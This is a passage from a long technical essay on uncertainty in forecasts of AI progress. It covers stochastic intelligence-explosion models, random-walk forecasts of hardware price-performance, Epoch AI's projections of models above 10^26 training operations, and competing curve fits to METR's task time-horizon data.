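Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and improvements arrive at a rate proportional to A^ε. They call this a Good process, after I. J. Good, who speculated in 1965 about machines that design better machines. If each improvement doubles A, each expected wait is 2^(−0.39) = 0.763 times the one before. Starting from 4.5 months, the expected waits sum to 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months. This is the mean explosion time, the average time until A becomes infinite in the model.

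They say repeatedly that such numbers illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development. The size of an improvement does not correspond directly to anything in data, and the model does not include computing power or training data as separate constraints.

With all the constants known, the 5% to 95% range around the mean of 19 months is 9.7 to 31.9 months. The range depends heavily on how lumpy progress is.

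| Effect of each improvement on A | Mean explosion time (months) | 5% to 95% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero |
| +10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

A few large improvements do not average out the way many small ones do. The tenfold case has the latest mean date but also the highest chance of an explosion within a year.

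As the explosion approaches, uncertainty about its date shrinks in calendar time but not relative to the time remaining. With doubling-sized improvements, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37% of its mean, because the process after any improvement is a faster copy of the process from the start. The mean remaining time is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and there is always a 5% chance that the remaining time is less than 2.1 times the expected doubling time. A safety measure that takes twelve months to prepare, and must be ready in time with 95% probability, therefore has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time is 4.5 months at the outset, so even preparation that began then would start too late to meet the 95% requirement.

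Uncertainty about the exponent produces a much longer tail than this random variability does. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of the ratio λ/β with a 90% interval from 0.727 to 2.094, and an explosion requires a ratio above 1. Li and colleagues fit a distribution to that interval as an illustration, which gives a 74% chance of an explosion. If one happens, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. If the exponent were known to be 0.39, with doubling-sized improvements, their formula would give about a 1 in 7,000 chance of waiting more than five years.

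In the smooth version of the model, which Li and colleagues use for these percentages, the explosion time is 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate. The explosion time exceeds t when ε lies between zero and 1/(gt). If the probability density of ε near zero is roughly constant, the probability that ε falls in that range is proportional to the range's width, and so to 1/t. Here it is about 8.7 months divided by t. Because this probability falls so slowly as t grows, the mean explosion time is infinite, even though an explosion is certain whenever ε is above zero.

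The yearly milestone behaves the same way if a forecaster considers every yearly rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. That forecaster also gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving next year. The probability that it is still missing after n years is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all p, which is 1/(n + 1), or 9% after ten years. The average wait is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The doubtful forecaster's average wait was only 5.6 years because 10% was the lowest rate on the list. An infinite mean therefore reflects a judgement about rates very close to zero. Data can hardly test that judgement, so a median or a 90% date is safer to report.

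The outer loop should also draw different models. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. In the smooth version, any delay removes the explosion, whatever the exponent. Growth remains extraordinarily fast. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. The delay would change a forecast of the explosion date from 17 months to never, but it might have far less effect on a forecast of when A reaches some large finite value. A forecaster would do well to pick a milestone that all the models can reach before treating such a gap as uncertainty about AI.

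Li and colleagues calculate how much evidence an ideal observer would need to tell whether progress is accelerating. The observer knows the initial rate of improvements and, after watching a fixed number arrive, decides between two hypotheses. Either improvements arrive at a steady rate, which makes A grow exponentially, or each one raises the logarithm of the rate by a known amount ℓ. When ℓ is small, the observer needs roughly 3.2/ℓ^(2/3) improvements for a 5% chance of error under either hypothesis. After k improvements, the log rates under the two hypotheses differ by kℓ, and the evidence from each wait between improvements grows with the square of that difference. The total evidence after n improvements is therefore proportional to ℓ²n³.

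If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which take 6.6 months on average and leave 10 months before the explosion. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs only nine, but they take 17.3 months on average and leave 1.7 months. If each improvement is tenfold, about eight days remain.

No real observer would do so well. If the initial rate is unknown, a calculation that Li and colleagues have not turned into a proof suggests that the observer would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. If ℓ is unknown and may be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough, since a very slight acceleration looks the same as steady progress. An observer who checks again after every improvement would also need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms. Improvements are also hard to count. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models,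 and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

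## Hardware trends as a random walk, and what the random walk leaves out

Moore's law is best known as the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip will double every two years. In its general form, it holds that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year. Forecasters usually apply it by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of past costs. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) replaces the line with a random walk, derives a formula for how large its forecast errors should be, and tests the formula on the price histories of dozens of products, from transistors to Japanese beer.

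The two models look almost alike:

Straight line: y_t = y_0 + μt + e_t

Random walk: y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, μ is the yearly drift (negative if the cost is falling), and e_t and n_t are noise that averages zero. The models differ in how a surprise affects later forecasts. Suppose a shortage pushes the price of memory chips 20% above the trend. The straight-line model forecasts that next year's price will be back on the line. Under the random walk, next year's change starts from the higher price, so all later forecasts are 20% higher too. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for short forecasts.

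### How the errors grow

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take today's log cost and add τ times the estimated drift, which is the average of the last m yearly changes in log cost. Each change is the true drift μ plus that year's noise, so the estimate equals μ plus the average of m noise terms. If the noise is independent from year to year with variance σ², the estimated drift has variance σ²/m.

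The forecast then goes wrong in two ways. The τ future years each bring new noise, with a total variance of σ²τ. The error in the drift also repeats in every one of those years, so it is multiplied by τ and its variance by τ². The future noise is independent of the past noise that distorted the estimate, so the variances add:

Var(error) = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term is random variability and the second is parameter uncertainty. They grow like the two parts of the bent coin's variance. The table uses σ = 0.2 and m = 16.

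| Years ahead (τ) | Variance from noise | Variance from drift | Standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 3.1 |
| 32 | 1.28 | 2.56 | 1.96 | 7.1 |

The two terms are equal when τ = m. When the forecast horizon is longer than the record, error in the estimated growth rate (the drift) is the larger term. For a 16-year forecast, doubling the record to 32 changes reduces the typical error from a factor of 3.1 to a factor of 2.7, and even a perfectly known drift would leave a factor of 2.2.

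A forecaster doesn't know σ either and has to estimate it from the same m changes. If those years happen to be calm, the forecaster underestimates the noise. Dividing a normally distributed error by an estimated standard deviation gives a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. With m = 16, a 95% range extends 2.13 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, so the 16-year range becomes a factor of 11 in each direction rather than 9. With five changes, it extends 2.78 standard deviations each way.

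### Surprises that carry over

The formula also assumes that a good year says nothing about the next. Farmer and Lafond relax this by letting a share θ of each year's surprise reappear in the following year's change:

y_t − y_(t−1) = μ + v_t + θv_(t−1).

If σ² still denotes the variance of a yearly change, the error variance becomes

σ²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²),

which reduces to the earlier formula when θ is zero. At θ = 0.63, the value that best fits their data, a surprise of 1 eventually moves the cost by 1.63. The yearly changes understate this because they show the surprise in two separate instalments. In the worked example, the standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.58 at 4 years and from 1.13 to 1.53 at 16, which makes the typical 16-year error a factor of 4.6.

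Part of the carry-over may come from how the data were recorded. Many of the yearly costs are averages over the year, and averaging a pure random walk produces a θ of about 0.27, which is also the mean of Farmer and Lafond's estimates for individual technologies after they excluded eight unreliable ones. Averaging can't explain the rest of the 0.63. The higher value probably reflects slow changes in the drift, which the model leaves out.

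### Fifty-three technologies and a great deal of milk

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each year in each record, they estimated the drift and the noise from the five yearly changes up to that year, then forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

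The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts. With independent noise, the predicted squared errors were only about half the observed ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the two match at nearly all horizons. After Farmer and Lafond rescaled the errors, those from different technologies and horizons fell close to a single Student t curve. Progress more than about 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few records are long enough to test this. Longer estimation windows, up to the 16 changes tested in detail, also gave smaller errors, as one would expect if drifts are fairly stable.

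This is good evidence, but not as strong as the number of forecasts implies. The forecasts overlap, so one unusual year makes many of them less accurate. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by simulating the whole dataset from their model many times and running the same forecasts on the simulated records. Technologies with longer records also supply more forecasts. The 79-year series for US milk supplies about a fifth of the 6,391, and the four hardware series together supply about a sixth. Giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

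Farmer and Lafond's selection of technologies is harder to justify because they applied their test for falling costs to the complete records. A technology whose improvement later stalled was therefore more likely to be excluded. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to exclude. The 13 excluded series include US nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year.

Computer hardware improved much faster than most of the sample and was also noisier.

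| Technology | Years of data | Yearly fall in cost | Noise (σ) | Carry-over (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| DRAM memory | 37 | 36% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 0.32 | −0.15 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 30% | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Solar modules, for comparison | 34 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Across all the technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that noise rises with drift, at roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the drift. Memory chips and laser diodes fit this relation well. Transistors and hard disks had noise of 0.24 and 0.32, below the predicted 0.40 and 0.46. All four hardware series also have a θ well below 0.63. A general-purpose setting may therefore make the error range for chips somewhat too wide, but such short records give poor estimates of θ.

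### The same method on today's AI chips

Epoch AI fits a line to the price-performance of AI chips and estimates growth of 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%. A random walk gives about 40% a year from the same data, because it estimates drift from the first and last points alone. Epoch AI puts average performance at 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, a 2.5-fold rise in 11 quarterly steps. The fitted line is steeper because price-performance dipped after the first quarter and hardly rose in the last one, which affects the random walk's estimate more.

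The quarterly averages implied by Epoch AI's sales table rose by an average of 8.5 log points a quarter, with a standard deviation of 9.6. If the deviations from that average are treated as independent noise, the 90% range for the annual growth rate is 14% to 73%, almost twice as wide as Epoch AI's. Over the next five years, the median is a 5.4-fold improvement and the 90% range is 1.5-fold to 20-fold. Extending Epoch AI's range of growth rates over the same period would give 4.7-fold to 12.6-fold. Error in the estimated drift, or average growth rate, contributes more variance than the quarterly noise after 11 quarters and makes up 65% of the variance at five years.

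Even the random walk fits poorly, though it seems the more natural model here, since the gain from a new generation of chips does not reverse the following year. Successive quarterly changes have a correlation of about 0.6, because buyers took more than a year to move to the Blackwell generation. The carry-over model can't produce a correlation above 0.5 for any θ. Eleven changes are too few to say much more, except that the true range is probably wider still.

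In a study that predates these data, Epoch AI found that operations per second per dollar had doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs used in machine learning. Over the same 11 quarters, that trend predicts a 2.5-fold improvement, which is what happened. Halfway through, the prediction would have looked wrong, because by the third quarter of 2024 the trend implied a 65% improvement and the actual average had risen about 13%. The final agreement is partly luck, since the study compared individual GPUs and the new series averages over everything sold.

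### If the process changes

The formula assumes that costs keep following the same process, with the same drift and noise, measured in the same units. Its error can be large if they don't. Suppose price-performance is growing at 40% a year, a drift of 0.34 in natural logs, and the drift halves after four years. By year 16 the forecast is too high by 12 × 0.17 = 2.04, or a factor of nearly eight, compared with a typical error of a factor of three in the worked example.

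Past changes of this kind appear as sharp breaks in trend in some of the 53 records. Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks, but the breaks enlarged the hindcast errors and so helped raise θ to 0.63. A forecaster who uses that value therefore allows for breaks as large and as frequent as those in the records for milk, chemicals and memory chips. That allowance may be too small for a limit that no earlier technology encountered.

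Another way to look for structural error is to try a different model. Wright's law makes cost depend on cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), the follow-up study, tested Wright's law and the time-based model on historical data and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. This is probably because production of most technologies grew roughly exponentially, which makes the two models' forecasts nearly the same. Their agreement therefore shows little about the risk of a break in the trend that neither model would predict.

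The two laws should make different predictions when production growth changes, as it has for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A simple version of Wright's law would therefore predict slower price-performance gains after 2023, but the gains became faster. One change of chip generation isn't enough to reject the law, because a product cycle can easily hide the effect of slower production growth.

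**Physical limits.** Rahman attributes much of the 36% yearly rise in 16-bit performance to more transistors and better manufacturing (*The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). Transistors can't shrink below a few atoms. Energy use is also limited, because erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Nvidia's H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. The practical limit is much closer to the H100's energy use, because one operation erases many bits and real circuits need a margin against errors.

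The date when hardware would reach such a limit is less uncertain than the limit's level. The energy efficiency of leading AI hardware has improved by 40% a year, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024). At that pace, hardware would reach the limit in about 14 years if a 100-fold improvement remains, and in about 20 years if a 1,000-fold improvement remains, though progress would presumably slow before then. The limit matters little in a five-year forecast, but in a 20-year forecast the random walk's symmetric errors are wrong, because they make outcomes above the trend as likely as outcomes below it, even though physics may exclude some of the higher ones.

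**Prices and margins.** Cost per operation can stop falling while chips continue to improve. In constant dollars, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, but it has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys 37 times as much. Slower performance growth and continued price increases would both reduce the drift. Lower margins can also raise price-performance without any improvement in the chips, so a price war would look like technical progress in this series. Epoch AI rates Google's TPU v6e at 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, more than twice the market average, partly because it values the chip at what Google pays to have it made, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's margin.

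Farmer and Lafond call the search for invariant units a ubiquitous problem in forecasting technology. It is awkward for AI chips because a chip can do more operations per second if each number has fewer bits. The H100 reaches about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Our World in Data avoids the problem by measuring every chip at 32 bits, which misses much of what newer chips are designed to do. Epoch AI multiplies operations by bit width, so the H100 gets the same score in either format. A developer who moves from 16 to 8 bits therefore doubles the operations in a training run without changing Epoch AI's series.

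The gains from smaller number formats have been large. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that raw operations per second rose only about 20% a year, with further improvement from these formats and from tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. But 16-bit numbers can be halved only four times before they reach a single bit, and formats may become too small for useful training well before that. A random walk fitted to a period with several format changes includes their gains in its drift and projects them forward indefinitely.

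Operations per second may also be the wrong measure for the work chips now do. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Running a trained model also depends on memory and on communication between chips, which an index of operations per second doesn't measure.

**Supply and power.** Leading AI supercomputers doubled in performance every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold a year. Factors unrelated to chip design, such as electricity supply, can limit the number of chips. If the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold, the electricity needed by the new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from an estimated 11 gigawatts for all AI data centres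 in 2024, that pace would lead to more than 350 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects on the order of 100 gigawatts. Unless efficiency improves faster, sales growth will have to slow.

A shortage of chips or power can also make the price series misleading. Buyers bid up prices, price-performance stagnates, and a forecaster may conclude that the technology has slowed.

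### Counting the models above 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI's 2025 report uses scenarios to represent part of the structural uncertainty in its forecast. It projects how many notable AI models will have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold for frontier models in California's SB-53. Epoch AI first estimates each year's largest training run from hardware spending, performance per dollar, and the length of the run. At the start of 2025, for example, $3 billion bought about 86,000 H100s at $35,000 each, including servers and networking. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

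The model then places the year's other training runs below the largest one, based on how training runs have been distributed since 2010. Two more inputs set the total number of notable models and the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, the model draws samples and counts those above the threshold.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
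|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

Epoch AI's charts put a shaded 80% band around each scenario. The bands cover only uncertainty in the inputs that all scenarios share, which are hardware price-performance, the length of training runs and the distribution of compute across models. Investment, the total number of models and the number near the frontier are fixed within each scenario, so treating the band around the median as an 80% range for the real count is overconfident. The range from 10 to 80 has no stated probability either, because Epoch AI calls the outer scenarios plausible extremes and gives them no weights. Turning the chart into one predictive distribution would require those weights.

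The hardware trend has little effect on this forecast, so even predicting chip prices perfectly would leave most of the uncertainty. In a sensitivity analysis, price-performance and training time had small effects on the count compared with the distribution of compute and the total number of models. Using the 2010 distribution of compute instead of the 2017 one can change the result by up to a factor of two.

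The scenarios also treat the inputs as independent, although a boom in investment might speed up hardware improvement or shorten training runs. Epoch AI manually corrected for one such link. The total electricity needed for all the projected training in 2030 was unreasonably high, so it cut the largest cluster from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive scenario and from $300 billion to $200 billion in the median one. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 gigawatts for training.

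Epoch AI tested the approach on past data. Forecasts for 2024 were off by an average of 5 models when they used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when they used data up to 2019. These results are encouraging, but the tests extended the trend in training compute directly instead of rebuilding it from investment and chip prices. They therefore provide little evidence about the part of the forecasting model that differs most between scenarios.

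*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a rival forecast, predicts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU AI Act's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, even though developers had long since passed the threshold.

### Where the count stands

The median scenario had 10 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2026, but early counts were lower. A list that Epoch AI compiled around the middle of 2025 has 33 models above 10²⁵, of which only two are estimated to be above 10²⁶: Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts still estimated that only a few models were above 10²⁶.

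Measurement error makes this comparison uncertain. Eight of the 33 models have no estimate. The list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, a figure inferred from limited information, and Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could move GPT-4.5 across the threshold. For the records it labels speculative, Epoch AI claims accuracy only to within a factor of 30. The count for the start of 2027 must also include the models released since, including GPT-6, and will rest on similar guesses wherever developers keep their training compute secret.

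Companies did change how they used their computers, however. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025) explains that most earlier language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text, as for the later stage, post-training. From around September 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning let companies reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model, and GPT-5 became the first in its series to use less training compute than its predecessor.

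Limited chip supply also held back larger training runs. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs, when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total, including those serving its customers. He expected no new pre-training run of that size until 2027, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The median scenario had models above 10²⁷ operations appearing about a year after the first one above 10²⁶, in early 2026.

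Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as pre-training. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that frontier training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, though a one-year pause would hardly show in a six-year average.

The low early count resembles the conservative scenario but had a different cause. In that scenario, AI progress disappoints and investment levels off once the clusters under construction are finished. In 2025, companies kept building data centres and used more of their compute for experiments, post-training and serving customers. A forecaster who took the low count as evidence for the conservative scenario would also have adopted its $30 billion limit on the largest cluster in 2030, which the count did not support.

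## Trend shapes that fit the past equally well

METR publishes the task results behind its time horizons, and several analysts have fitted different curves to those results. The curves nearly coincide over the years the data cover. But their forecasts of when AI systems will manage very long tasks differ by years, and one curve implies that AI systems almost certainly never will.

### From task results to a trend line

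METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable times, according to Drew Nguyen and Fithian, and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. Barry (2026), in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives a formula equivalent to

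P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a 12-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, an AI system has an 82% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 1.2 hours.

For each AI system, METR finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families, so that twenty variants of one problem don't dominate. For the confidence interval, METR resamples the families, then the tasks in them, then the attempts, and refits the curve each time.

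METR calculates the trend separately from the horizons. It takes the AI systems that were at the frontier when they were released, plots the logarithm of each horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope gives the doubling time. Release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so those estimates don't assume the straight-line trend seen in the plot. However, the fit treats each horizon as exactly known.

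Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also tried linear and hyperbolic growth in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the metric, but an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR rejects a logistic curve, or S-curve, because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and adds that small changes in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. That sensitivity is a reason to distrust any estimate of a ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is none.

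### Four curves and one set of results

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, replaced METR's two steps with one model from educational testing, known as item-response theory. An exam analyst gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of

discrimination × (ability − difficulty),

where discrimination measures how sharply a question separates strong students from weak ones. In Moss's version, the students are AI systems and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard.

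Moss modeled ability as a function of release date and tried four shapes. Linear growth in ability means exponential growth in the horizon, and quadratic growth means superexponential growth. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off. The table gives the mean date and 95% interval for two 50% horizons, using data through GPT-5.2.

| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
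|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic means are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Each interval is conditional on its own curve being right.

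Moss compared the curves by leaving out one observation at a time, predicting it from the rest, and adding up the log probabilities assigned to the actual outcomes. The totals differ by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie. A 6-point difference would mean odds of about 400 to 1 if the observations were independent, but they are far from it. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system repeats a task, its attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, while METR's model would predict about 60%. The test is also a weak check on the trend, because when one of an AI system's results is left out, its ability can still be estimated from the others. Hiding the newest AI systems altogether and seeing which curve best predicts them would be more informative.

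Within the power-law family, growth at least as fast as exponential fitted the data better than slower growth. This is consistent with the good fit of the saturating curve, which can rise steeply for years before it levels off.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data, so the task results contain almost no information about it. This is because the date is very sensitive to the recent doubling time. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. If it was 7 months at the start of 2023 and 4.3 months three years later, Moss's central estimate under the linear trend, it reaches zero in late 2030. With 3.7 or 5.1 months, the ends of Moss's 95% interval for the recent doubling time, the date becomes 2029 or 2034. Including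 or dropping a few AI systems is enough to change the recent doubling time by that much, so a hyperbola fitted to resampled data is unstable.

One of the METR staff who replied in the comments pointed out that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly superexponential power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and the scores then differed by only about 3 points. The longer record has a visible kink in 2024 that no single smooth curve follows well, but Moss did not fit two joined lines. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, treats the kink as a real break, from roughly threefold growth a year to tenfold. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending on compute.

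Most of the discussion concerned the 80% horizon. Moss distinguished an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length from an 80% chance on a random task of that length. The random-task horizon is much shorter because hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. Moss concluded that METR's 80% figures were about ten times too high. METR staff answered that their curve already pools easy and hard tasks of the same length, which makes it closer to the random-task version. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR measures the average-difficulty version. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the random-task definition is correct, but had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Moss's result probably differed because it included tasks whose human times are guesses, and errors in those guesses look like differences in difficulty.

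The choice of curve affects the dates more than this dispute does. Moving from the average-difficulty to the random-task definition delays the 125-year date by 20 months under the linear trend and by 10 months under the quadratic. With either definition, the linear trend puts the date about three years or more after the quadratic one.

### The case for a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that the data supported a plateau just as well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier AI systems released up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve typically missed the data by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential (average squared errors of 27 and 340).

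The comparison is biased towards the S-curve because Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, while METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. In minutes, the early AI systems barely affect the fit, because even a complete miss on GPT-4's four-minute horizon is a small error. The S-curve therefore describes mainly the last year or so of data, when growth in minutes looked almost linear. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison is unfair, and they offer their curve as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

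Later data can still test this S-curve, because it is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling would have to be below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

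Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step working that developers began to train explicitly in 2024. Progress looks exponential as long as a new technology takes off whenever an old one levels off. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

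No flattening had appeared by November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kinniment and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's suite, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Another breakthrough may well have arrived since, perhaps AI systems that help with AI research. But a model that allows a new S-curve whenever the old ones run out can't predict anything until someone specifies how often breakthroughs come, which Ge and colleagues leave to experts in the field.

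### A bend in the trend or in the measurement

The horizons used as data so far are themselves estimates from a model, and a mistake in that model can produce or hide a bend in the trend. Barry tested how much METR's modeling choices affect recent horizons, using the results available in March 2026.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | often a factor of 2 either way | also wide |
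| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the public tasks | usually 5–10% either way; 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | mostly lower |
| Noise in the human times | perhaps 30% lower (0–60%) | perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |
| Capping human times at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | little change |

METR's confidence intervals include only the choice of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of uncertainty.

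Fitting a logistic success curve can lower an AI system's estimated horizon when its results improve. When Barry altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts that a strong AI system will almost never fail a trivial task. When it does fail one, the fit can accommodate the failure only by making the whole curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Barry tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves with thicker tails and simple moving averages. The best predictor of results on unseen task families was a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system.

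Noise in the human times causes a similar bias, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose times METR has overestimated. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the 1.1 suite. Barry estimates that 80% of the guessed times are within a factor of four of the true times. Some corrections would instead raise the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

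Most of Barry's corrections are largest for the newest AI systems, which are near the end of the task suite, so they change the slope of the trend rather than shifting all horizons equally. If the measured horizons are right at the start of a year but the true ones are 30% lower than measured at the end, a measured doubling time of 4.3 months should be 5.3 months. Kwa (2026), in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, reports a colleague's warning that errors in the long tasks could have distorted METR's estimate of the acceleration in 2025.

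Nguyen and Fithian found their nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all AI systems. Their two models scored better than the shared-slope version on all 12 of their measures of predictive accuracy for unseen task families. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest systems.

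A flat stretch can make steady progress look like a break in the trend. If an AI system's ability rises at a constant rate, its horizon will jump from 2 to 30 minutes and then return to its earlier pace. However, METR's published horizons barely show this distortion. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI system's ability directly, without converting it to human time, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's plot may therefore track ability better than it tracks human time. That supports the view that the trend is straight, but weakens the claim that a point on it corresponds to a task of a given length.

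The problem is much worse for forecasts, because the longest tasks in the 1.1 suite take a person about 30 hours and its results cannot show how difficulty rises with length beyond that. Ordinary progress would send the horizon up very fast if difficulty rises slowly, but the horizon could stall if it rises steeply. A forecast of a 125-year horizon, like Moss's, extends this relation to tasks thousands of times longer than any in the suite, so its date would be uncertain even if the trend in ability were known.

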